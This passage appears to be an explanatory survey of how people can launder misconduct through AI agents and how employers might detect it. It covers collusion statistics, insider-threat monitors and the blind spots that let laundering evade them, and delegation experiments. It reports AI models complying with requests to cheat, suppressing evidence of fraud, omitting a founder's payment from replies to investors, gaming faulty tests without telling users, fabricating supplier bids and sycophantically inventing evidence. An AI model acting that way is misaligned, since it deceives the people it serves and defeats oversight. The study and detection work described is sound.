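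If an agent fills the second role, the result depends on who controls it. A clerk who writes the agent's instructions can bring q close to 1 without recruiting anyone. She doesn't have to share the money with the agent or tell it that anything is wrong. Two recorded approvals may then reflect one person's decision, much as when Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a two-person sign-off.

An agent that another department configures could be a useful second check, because nobody can bribe it and it can compare every invoice with the supplier register. However, its mistakes are likely to repeat. Wording that gets one false invoice past the agent will probably get the next one past it too, whereas a tired human checker misses different invoices on different days. If the same model both prepares and checks the order, it may make the same error twice, which raises q even if nobody is colluding. Using a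 different model for the check should reduce this problem, provided the clerk cannot change its settings.

Job rotation and mandatory holidays are related controls, since a stand-in may notice what the usual employee has been hiding. ACFE found that 27% of victim organisations had such a policy. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others, and the frauds against them lasted a median of 8 months instead of 12. Organisations with such a policy may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

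With a human-agent pair, an employer can rotate either party. A colleague could take over the clerk's work with the same agent, memory and settings, while the clerk works with a fresh agent on default settings. If the irregular approvals continue under the colleague, the agent's settings or memory are the more likely cause. If they continue where the clerk now works, her own conduct is the more likely cause. In a case of mutual drift, the irregular approvals might stop in both places, because each party's behaviour depended on the other's.

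### Working out who benefits

A correlation between two parties' acts does not show that anyone gains from them. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) measured the gains directly, using poker as its example. Two poker players can each follow the rules while helping each other at everyone else's expense. One might raise whenever the other does, to drive the remaining players out of the hand.

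The method starts with a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in the game. Every time a player acts, these estimates change. Adding up the changes that follow one player's acts gives that player's effect on everyone at the table, including themselves. A collusion table averages these effects over many hands. In this invented example, the units are dollars per hand:

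| Effect on | Ann's acts | Ben's acts | Cara's acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | +6 | −2 |
| Ben | +5 | −2 | −1 |
| Cara | −4 | −4 | +3 |

Ann's acts raise Ben's expected winnings by $5 a hand and lower her own by $1. Each column adds up to zero because one player's gain is another's loss. Mazrooei and colleagues derive two scores for each pair:

- Total impact is the sum of the pair's effects on themselves and each other. For Ann and Ben it is −1 + 6 + 5 − 2 = 8. For each of the other pairs it is −4.
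- Marginal impact is how much better each player treats the partner than everyone else. Ann's acts are worth 5 − (−4) = 9 more to Ben than to Cara, and Ben's are worth 6 − (−4) = 10 more to Ann than to Cara, for a total of 19. The other pairs score −10 and −9.

The researchers knew of no suitable data on human players that included known colluders, so they created 14 computer players, seven strong and seven weak. Each set of seven included two colluders, who valued their partner's winnings at 90% of their own. Every trio played a million hands. Of the 91 pairs, the two colluding pairs had the two highest total impacts under one value function and ranked first and fourth under another. The weak colluders lost money overall, so a monitor that looked only for big winners would have missed them.

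The method also flagged innocent programs that always helped whoever sat to their right, or to their left, with no arrangement between them. Under the first value function, a pair of these accidental colluders had a marginal impact of 120 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, higher than the strong colluders' 109. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to decide which pairs to investigate. The method also needs a lot of data. The colluding pairs still ranked in the top four with 100,000 hands per trio, but a clerk who processes 20 orders a day would take about 20 years to process that many.

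An agent has no winnings, so a collusion table for a human-agent pair would need to track effects on other parties, such as the bidders and the employer. Suppose the brother-in-law's firm has a 20% chance of winning a tender. The clerk's scoring bonus raises that chance to 85%, and the agent's ranking raises it to 100%. The table would attribute 65 percentage points to the clerk and 15 to the agent. But if the value function didn't reflect the bonus until the agent applied it, all 80 points would be attributed to the agent, and the clerk would look innocent. Laundering could therefore hide the clerk's part from this method too, unless the value function accounts for how the agent will respond to its settings.

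*Information Theoretic Approach to Detect Collusion in Multi-Agent Games* (Bonjour, 2022) presents a method that doesn't require estimating payoffs. It uses mutual information, which is the log-ratio score for unexpected combinations, averaged over all combinations of acts. For the pair with 16 coincidences in 200 requests, mutual information is about 0.26 bits per request, compared with zero if the acts were independent. Bonjour found it a good indicator of collusion in rock-paper-scissors and poker. Players in those games are supposed to act independently, whereas even an honest agent responds to its operator.

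### Removing a suspected group

In academic peer review, rings of reviewers sometimes trade favourable scores. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a group's influence by deleting its reviews and recalculating the results. One test measures how many of the group's own papers lose their place, and another how far competing papers' scores rise. A third test, without deleting reviews, checks for unusual disagreement among reviewers of the group's papers. Each test compares the suspected group with 200 random groups of the same size and uses a significance threshold of 1%.

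The researchers used scores from 2,594 submissions to ICLR 2021, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers' identities were secret, so the researchers assigned reviewers to papers at random and then altered the scores to create rings of 2 to 150 members. Ring members reviewed one another's papers 2.5 times as often as chance would predict.

The test based on competing papers was almost certain to detect rings that marked down rivals once they had about 20 members. The test based on the group's own papers needed about 50 members. The disagreement test needed at least 80, and missed subtler strategies even at 150. Used together, the tests were nearly certain to detect rings of about 20. Each test had a false positive rate below 1%. In a smaller set of reviews, with 136 reviewers, the combined tests reliably detected most kinds of ring at about 25 members.

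Those results assume that someone has already identified the group to test. The team also searched 6,385 reviewers without a suspected group to start from. They grouped people by expertise and institution, then added or removed individuals wherever that made a group look more suspicious. A broad list of suspects included about 80% of the ring's members, and about 55% of the people on it were guilty. On a stricter list, over 90% of the people were guilty when the ring was larger, but the list included only about 20% of the members.

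The 55% precision can't apply to small rings. The broad list contained about 150 people even when the ring was small, so with a ring of 30, at most 20% of those listed could have been guilty. With a ring of two, the maximum would be just over 1%.

An employer looking for human-agent misconduct can skip the blind search because it already knows which clerk uses which agent. It can also apply the idea of removal to decisions instead of people, by rescoring each of the clerk's tenders without her changes to the settings. If her changes repeatedly turn one firm from a loser into a winner, and other clerks' changes have no such pattern, the employer has reason to ask her why. She may have a good answer, such as a company policy of favouring local suppliers.

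Removal stops working when most of the reviewers belong to the ring, because the ring then determines what looks normal. Comparing a human-agent pair with its peers fails in the same way when all the pairs change together.

### Insider-threat detection

Systems that look for dishonest employees typically score people one at a time. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) simulated a company of 42 people, eight of them malicious. Over ten runs, a monitor that combined fixed rules with each person's baseline had an average F1 of 0.567. Adding evidence about people's intentions and the content of their emails raised it to 0.774. Requiring at least two kinds of evidence before confirming an alert raised it to 0.898, and an email classifier trained on messages from the energy company Enron brought it to 0.944.

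The more accurate versions took longer to confirm an alert. The average delay after an insider's first malicious act was about 16 simulation steps for the 0.774 version, 53 for the 0.898 version and 83 for the last. A dishonest payment could clear well before the alert was confirmed.

These scores would also look worse in a real company, where far fewer than 8 in 42 people are likely to be malicious. The 0.774 version flagged roughly 14% of the innocent people. In a company of 10,000 people with 10 guilty employees, it would make about 1,360 false accusations and 10 correct ones. The 0.898 version would make about 55 false accusations and 8 correct ones. The most accurate version made no false accusations, but it was tested on only 34 innocent people in each of ten runs, so its actual false positive rate could still be close to 1%.

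The evidence about intentions is also hard to obtain outside a simulation. The simulated people had explicit goals and plans, which helped generate the clues the monitor used. No employer has a comparable record of what its staff intend. The two-kinds-of-evidence rule seems more likely to work elsewhere, since it also improved results on CERT r4.2, a standard insider-threat benchmark of company logs.

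Kausar and colleagues leave collusion to future work, and their scoring system would be poorly suited to detecting laundering. Each person has a trust score, and the monitor needs more evidence to confirm an alert against someone with a higher score. If a confirmed alert turns out to be false, the person's score rises. A clerk whose agent does the questionable work would keep her own record clean, and an investigation that cleared her would make the next alert slightly less likely.

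### An accomplice without motives

People have developed many ways to prevent and punish collusion, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes an AI equivalent for each. It covers collusion among AI agents, so not all of it applies when one party is human.

| Mechanism | Example among people | Proposed equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
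| Sanctions | Fines, debarment, prison | Reward penalties, loss of tools, exclusion from a platform |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report; agents built to detect and report collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on bids | Logs of messages, actions and memory; random audits; replay |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Limits on communication; a mix of different models |
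| Governance | Staff rotation, independent observers | Rotating model versions; separating those who run agents from those who oversee them |

Idowu and colleagues identify several gaps in this scheme. Investigators may be unable to trace a collusive outcome to a particular agent or training decision. Developers can copy, modify or reset a sanctioned agent with almost no effort, so it is unclear when it counts as a new one. An agent may not be aware that it is colluding, so it would have nothing to confess. Monitors also struggle to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and agents may learn to evade them.

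In a human-agent pair, at least the human has a stable identity and can be disciplined. But collusion is harder to distinguish from cooperation, because the pair exists to cooperate. Many detection methods are also designed for a different form of collusion. Armbruster and colleagues distinguish colluders who act alike, such as reviewers who inflate one another's scores, from those whose acts are complementary. The clerk and her agent are in the second group, since she changes the settings and it ranks the bids. A method that looks for similar behavior would not find them.

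The difference between an AI agent and a human accomplice is clearest in leniency, which works by making each conspirator afraid that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Having an accomplice can give an employee a reason to confess. Suppose she gains 40 from a fraud, loses 100 if caught, and has a 20% chance of being caught by investigators. Staying silent is worth 40 − 20 = 20 on average. Confessing in exchange for immunity, and giving up the gain, is worth zero, so she stays silent. If there is also a 50% chance that her accomplice will confess, her chance of being caught rises to 60%. Silence is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 on average, so she does better to confess.

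An agent has no salary to protect and no fear of prison, so an offer of immunity may not persuade it to report a fraud. If it never reports anything, the employee's chance of being caught falls back to 20%. But the employer can simply instruct the agent to report suspicious requests, or choose a model whose developer has trained it to do so. If the agent reported half of all such frauds, the employee would face the same risk as with a human accomplice who had a 50% chance of confessing.

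That would not help much with careful laundering. An agent that knows nothing about the clerk's brother-in-law has no reason to report her tender. To report steering, the agent would have to recognise that its own advice was the problem. False reports are also a risk, and Idowu and colleagues warn that checking them could overwhelm the system. A report that points to a logged action, such as a changed setting, would be easier to verify than an agent's summary of what it believes happened.

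Counterfactual replay is impossible with a human accomplice, but investigators can repeat it many times with an AI agent. They might rerun the clerk's tender 100 times with her settings and 100 times with the defaults. If her brother-in-law's firm won 90 times with her settings and 15 times with the defaults, the settings clearly affected the result, although her reasons for choosing them would still be unknown. The comparison is less reliable if the provider has since updated or withdrawn the model.

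Sanctions also work differently when one model serves many users. Withdrawing the model would penalise every other clerk who relies on it, and wiping the memory of this clerk's agent could destroy evidence. But a shared model allows a comparison that no human accomplice could provide. If the model skips ownership checks for one clerk but performs them for 500 others on similar orders, the cause is probably her instructions, her settings or the agent's memory of working with her. If it skips them for everyone, the model or a company-wide setting is a more likely cause. Sharing a model also makes misconduct easier to spread, because a prompt that gets one clerk's agent to skip the check will probably work for her colleagues, and she can email it to them.

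## Experiments on people who cheat through an AI agent

A clerk who emails a colleague a prompt for skipping the ownership check has had to put into words what she wants, but other ways of directing an agent let her be less explicit. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine will do it for them without being told exactly how. The paper reports 13 experiments in four main studies and is the closest thing to a controlled test of laundering.

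### Dice, rules and a dial

The first two studies used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls (6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1, 3), so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Earlier research found that cheating at this task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

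In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported their own rolls. The others delegated the reports to a simple program, each through a different interface:

- **Explicit rules.** The participant entered the number to report for each possible roll. Cheating meant writing, for example, that a 1 should become a 6.
- **Training data.** The participant chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One was honest, one was sometimes inflated and one was all sixes. Each set had ten rolls but only five reports, to imitate the uncertainty of training a system on data that nobody has read in full.
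- **A goal dial.** The participant chose one of seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program converted the setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then altered randomly chosen rolls until the reports added up to it.

| Method of reporting | Honest participants | 95% confidence interval, study 1 | 95% confidence interval, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
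| Explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Goal dial | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. Its figures, which cover only those who did, closely match the first study's.

The 15% is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it without thinking would have had a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%, of landing there. Carelessness would also have put about 14% at full profit, but far more people chose that setting. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated using the dial chose full profit, which is at least 28% of everyone who used it. The main findings also held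 when the researchers compared reported rolls instead of categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

### Moral cost and deniability

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. A person who writes "if 1, report 6" spells out the lie and feels most of that discomfort. If she instead turns a dial toward profit, she expresses only a preference and the program produces the lie, so she can tell herself, and later her employer, that she never asked for it. The clerk's scoring bonus for nearby firms offers the same protection.

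The order of the four groups fits this account well, but some other results don't. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall so far with explicit rules, which offer little deniability. Perhaps having a machine file the report creates some distance even when the person has written every word of the lie. About half of the participants chose to delegate whatever the interface, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when it was vague. People therefore do not seem to have sought deniability, though many used it once they had it. The researchers also asked about guilt and other moral emotions, and found no clear pattern. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that people have a moral compass but that delegation makes it easier to ignore.

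People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw agents' past die-roll reports before picking one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A clerk with access to several models could likewise find and use the most lenient one, and the log would record only the model's name.

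### Instructions in ordinary language

The third study used written instructions, which is how most people direct current agents. In it, 390 people each wrote two sets of instructions for reporting die rolls, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Requests to the human and the chatbot did not clearly differ.

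Independent raters read the same instructions and judged that 40% asked for cheating. Most of the gap between the raters' and writers' judgments came from partial cheating, which the raters saw in 25% of instructions and the writers in 10%. Some writers may have been reluctant to admit what they had hinted at, or some raters may have read too much into clumsy wording. An investigator who reads a clerk's prompts would also have difficulty telling a hint from clumsy wording.

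The researchers then tested who would carry out the instructions. They recruited 975 people as human agents and paid them up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted full cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions, so it was not caused by people writing differently to machines. In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

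The fourth study used a tax-reporting task instead of a dice task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. After exclusions, 695 people had given instructions and 869 others had acted as human agents. This time people did want slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but independent raters who read the instructions did not detect it.

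The fuller breakdown of responses to full-cheating requests, from the manuscript by Köbis and colleagues, changes the picture of the human agents somewhat.

| Agent | Declared all income | Declared some | Declared none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Human and AI agents were fully honest equally often. The main difference was that human agents more often complied only partly, declaring some of the income when the writer wanted none declared. In this setting, replacing a human accomplice with a machine would make each fraud larger but not make fraud more frequent. The fraud might also be easier to notice, since a tax return that declares no income stands out more than one that declares four fifths of it. In the die-roll study, by contrast, human agents often refused to cheat and reported honestly.

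### Warnings and prohibitions

The researchers then tried to stop the models from complying. They wrote three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a roll (or income) is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which the user does not see, or at the end of the user's instructions, making six variants.

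In the die-roll task, all six reminders led GPT-4 to refuse most of the time. The other three models still usually complied unless the user's instructions ended with the outright ban. Across the models, this ban had an odds ratio of 0.008, which would reduce a compliance rate of 95% to about 13%. It also worked best in the tax task, with an odds ratio of 0.06. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no statistically significant effect in that task, while all the reminders at the end of the user's instructions produced mostly honest behaviour in every model except Llama.

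A dishonest clerk will not add a ban on cheating to her own prompts, so the employer's software would have to add it for her. Köbis and colleagues consider such bans hard to scale, because someone has to write one for each task. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose chatbot, but less so for a purchasing department, which already has written rules about relatives, references and certificates. However, a ban on skipping the ownership check would not have stopped the clerk who switched the check off through a setting that the rules let her change.

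### Small stakes and strangers

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice. It is unclear which way this biases the results. People may cheat more readily when the sum is trivial and the loser is a research budget, or they may think 25 cents isn't worth a lie. The clerk has much more to gain from her brother-in-law's contract, but she could also lose her job. Participants in the tax study did care about the victim, the Red Cross, rating their support for it at 5.7 out of 7.

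The baseline of 95% honesty is also unusually high for this task. Participants saw their rolls on the researchers' screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private. Delegation may increase dishonesty less in settings where people already misreport somewhat on their own.

Participants came from an online recruitment platform and delegated once, to an agent they had never used before. The researchers acknowledge that participants had no colleagues to collude with. The experiments can therefore show how readily people use a machine to cheat for them, but they involve no steering or mutual drift.

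Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In the social games studied in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated others about as well when a partner had chosen to delegate to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more prosocial behaviour with delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. These results limit the general claim that delegation harms conduct, but they don't contradict the die-roll result, because neither game gave people a machine to lie for them.

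### What has changed since

GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 are all old models by now, and no one appears to have repeated the die-roll or tax studies on 2026 models. Tests of other dishonest requests suggest that compliance now varies greatly between models.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) told 16 models, acting as company agents, to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. Twelve complied in at least half of their runs, and seven of those complied every time. The other four, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, always refused, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice. A model's willingness to tell a small lie is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will cover up a crime, and perhaps vice versa.

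*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) gave harmful tasks to agents that operate a phone. GPT-5.4 refused 38 of 50 tasks and completed 3. The other four agents almost never refused, and each completed at least 39. Models varied similarly in a test of academic fraud described in Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*. Persistent users could get help from all 13 models tested, though Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. One of the two people behind that test was an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity.

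Longer reasoning may explain part of the improvement. Many newer models reason at length before answering, which none of the four models in the die-roll study did, and *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned. However, in the evidence-suppression test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro usually covered up fraud and violence even after reasoning explicitly that they were doing so.

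System-level instructions also work unevenly. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in simulations where an agent might resort to blackmail, espionage or murder. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models did so in 0–1% of runs under every instruction, even one telling them that nobody would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still did so in 73% of runs with safety instructions. Nobody in these simulations asked for the harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about laundering.

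*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant recent case, a July 2026 simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. He asked it to tell investors that $180,000 would be distributed, and it sent 11 notices. The company's files listed a $35,000 payment to the founder and included a lawyer's instruction not to send any notice until she had approved the figure. When an investor questioned the amount, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that omitted the payment. The founder then called the payment an outdated spreadsheet line and asked the agent to tidy it up, so the agent removed it. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment.

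In other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice or warned the investors without telling the founder. The researchers were searching for failures, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests why improved refusals may be less effective against laundering than against open requests. The agent refused the one request that was plainly a forgery but carried out the ones the founder had presented as routine, so his own record would contain a request to clean up a spreadsheet.

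### What the reports alone reveal

The researchers could classify every participant because they knew the true rolls, but an employer might have only the reports. A fair die averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.71, so the average of ten honest reports has a standard error of 1.71/√10, or 0.54. An average of 4.5 over ten reports is therefore 1.85 standard errors above the expected value. Honest rolls produce an average at least that high about 4% of the time, so around 390 of 10,000 honest pairs would look this suspicious.

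Now suppose that 100 pairs file ten reports each, and that all 1,000 reports average 4.5. The standard error falls to 0.054, so the excess is 18.5 standard errors, which chance can't explain. The employer knows that some of the pairs cheated but still can't prove that any particular pair with an average of 4.5 did.

You can't tell from the overall average how many pairs are cheating, either. Every pair might be adding one point per roll, or 40 pairs might be reporting only sixes while the other 60 are honest. The individual reports would make it easy to distinguish these cases, because an honest pair reports ten sixes about once in 60 million attempts. The dial's program would be harder to catch at its middle settings, because it spread a moderate excess over randomly chosen rolls.

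A longer record makes cheating easier to detect. If the employer monitors 10,000 pairs and sets the threshold so that the expected number of false alarms is 0.05, a pair that adds one point per roll has about an even chance of crossing it after 57 reports. A busy clerk produces that many in a few days. But unlike the average roll of a fair die, the share of her orders that should be urgent isn't known in advance.

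An agent's log can make the statistics unnecessary. In the experiments, the program received each true roll and produced each report, so a log of both would prove every false report individually. Köbis and colleagues note that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people. Even with such a log, it would still be unclear whether the person wanted the false report.

### What each interface leaves in the log

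| Interface | Entry in the log | Evidence of what the person wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | "If 1, report 6" | Direct: she wrote the false report herself |
| Training data | Her choice of data set | Strong if the log also keeps the examples she saw |
| Goal dial | A setting from 1 to 7 | Weak: she preferred profit to accuracy |
| Ordinary language | Her message | Anything from an order to a hint |

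An incriminating dial setting is weak evidence, because the experiment suggests that most people who chose one would not have put the lie in writing. Participants were assigned to interfaces at random, so about 25% of those given the dial would presumably have written a false rule if they had been given the rule-writing interface. Even if all of them turned the dial away from accuracy, they would make up only about 29% of the 85% who did so.

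With newer agents, a user's goal is even weaker evidence of what the user intended, because some of these agents cheat when nobody wants them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did in 240. The three models that cheated clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of their cheating episodes. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 44 model versions and found cheating in 64% of 2,640 episodes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while running a simulated vending business for profit.

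A clerk who told her agent to cut costs could therefore say, truthfully, that she neither requested nor knew about an invented bid, and a dishonest colleague could make the same claim. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on tax theory, describes an equivalent problem for governments. When an agent makes choices by a hidden rule, taxpayers who want different things can have the same observed income.

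The agent's own messages can sometimes help to detect misconduct. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that purchasing agents that broke rules on approved vendors openly justified the violations instead of concealing them. Such a justification proves that the agent was aware of the rule it broke. It is evidence against the clerk only if the log also shows that she opened the message.

### Designing for evidence of intent

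Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. Software could, for example, turn a vague setting into an explicit rule before it takes effect. If the clerk adds a bonus for nearby firms, the software could rescore her last ten tenders and show her that one firm would have won four more of them. She would then have to confirm the change, and the log would keep the preview, her confirmation and the previous setting.

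If the moral-cost account is right, a preview would deter some people from cheating and leave better evidence against those who still cheat. In the die-roll task, it would make the dial more like the explicit rules, under which 75% of people were honest, compared with 15% using the dial. The researchers did not test this, and the improvement might be smaller, since people may find it easier to confirm a lie the software has written than to write one themselves.

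Some choices should not be adjustable. An employer can let clerks trade speed against thoroughness while fixing the accuracy of anything the agent reports. It can also let them do the work by hand, which may be less of a burden than it sounds. In both the die-roll and the tax studies, 74% of the people who had tried all the methods said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

The software that produces the preview should be separate from the agent. Otherwise, an agent that is steering the clerk could describe a waiver as a formality in the preview too, and her confirmation would wrongly become evidence against her. A confirmation given in four seconds shows only that she clicked. To get evidence that she understood the preview, an employer would have to ask her a question that she could answer only by reading it.

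## Models and experiments on agents that lead their users astray

When an agent tells a clerk that a missing safety certificate is a formality, it may only be agreeing with what the clerk already half believes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such agreement can lead a person to a confident false belief. The model is meant to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. Its agent therefore only talks and has no tools, but the mechanism could work equally well on a belief about lifting gear.

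### How agreement builds a false belief

The user in the model is unsure about one yes-or-no fact. Suppose the question is whether uncertified lifting gear is more dangerous than certified gear, and the true answer is yes. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her current belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that uncertified gear is more dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
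2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence. Each supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability 1 − π, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents the evidence if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

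The number π is the chatbot's sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025.

A trusting user assumes that π is zero. She therefore expects a message to favour the false answer with probability 3/5 if that answer is right and 2/5 if it is wrong. Each message for the false answer multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, and each message against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts with even odds, 11 more messages for the false answer than against it bring her odds to 86 to 1, or 98.9% confidence, and 12 more bring them to 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

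The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted the users who at any point became 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), almost none did. The rate was significantly higher at every other value, even 0.1, and it reached 50% at π = 1, where the chatbot's reports no longer depend on the evidence.

The model's rules also imply rates between these extremes. For a conversation of unlimited length, they work out as follows, and the 100-round limit makes most of them somewhat lower:

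| Sycophancy rate (π) | Chatbot that may invent evidence | Chatbot that reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The more strongly a user believes the false answer, the more often she receives messages that support it. At π = 0.5, a user who thinks both answers are equally likely receives messages for the false answer 45% of the time, so the truth has a slight advantage. That advantage disappears once she is 60% sure of the false answer. When she is 92% sure, 66% of the messages support the false answer.

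Neither party aims at this result. The user wants the truth and reasons perfectly from what she is told. The chatbot supports whatever she said last, and would have supported the true answer just as readily. An investigator would therefore find no plan to mislead her in the conversation.

Chandra and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's agreement with users helped mislead them, beyond the effect of its made-up claims. They simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user thought. It also misled some users, but the sycophantic chatbot misled more at every value of π above zero.

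### Truthful chatbots and warned users

A sycophantic chatbot that can't invent evidence can still favor the user's view by choosing which of two true pieces to mention. When the user states the false answer, both pieces contradict her 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so the chatbot can truthfully support her in the other 64% of rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the number of users who became sure of the false answer, but the number still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

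Another remedy is to warn the user. In the model, a warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how often this one is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her estimate along with her belief about the lifting gear. Warnings lowered the rate of false certainty at every value of π. The rate was still significantly above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and fell again from 0.6 upward, because a warned user soon notices a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything.

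The two remedies work poorly together. With a warned user and a truthful chatbot, the rate rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upward. Warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful sycophant than to the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a biased selection of facts is harder to detect statistically than fabrication. If so, an employer who requires the agent to cite a genuine source for every claim will face less steering, but the remaining steering will be harder to spot.

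### What the model leaves out

The user in the model has no other source of information, whereas a clerk has colleagues, suppliers and a rulebook. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) develops a related model that accounts for how genuine the user's sources are and how much she enjoys flattery. It also has a tipping point, beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial leaning, and her opinion can settle in either of two stable states.

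The user also has nothing to gain from either answer. A clerk who would save an afternoon's work by skipping the certificate might give a convenient message more weight than it deserves, so the model probably understates the risk in this respect. The model does capture influence in both directions, which matters in practice. In the chat logs of people with delusions, Mehta and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the person as well as the person's influence on the chatbot.

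For detecting misconduct, the model's most important omission is the user's actions. The 99% threshold stands for the confidence at which someone might act on a false belief, but the model does not include the act, a rule against it or a victim. It can explain how a clerk comes to believe that certificates are a formality, but it cannot predict whether she would then sign a waiver that she knows the company forbids.

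Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that long reliance on a sycophantic chatbot can alter someone's sense of which reality they share with other people, without necessarily giving them a delusion. This, rather than false beliefs, may be the main change in the person. A clerk who discusses every order with her agent and none with her colleagues could lose track of what the rest of the office considers normal, even if each of her beliefs is true.

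### A test with true but one-sided examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether true examples can mislead people. In a version of a classic puzzle, 557 participants tried to discover the rule behind a sequence of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two.

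The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot, all based on GPT-5.1. The version with no special instructions about examples did worst.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
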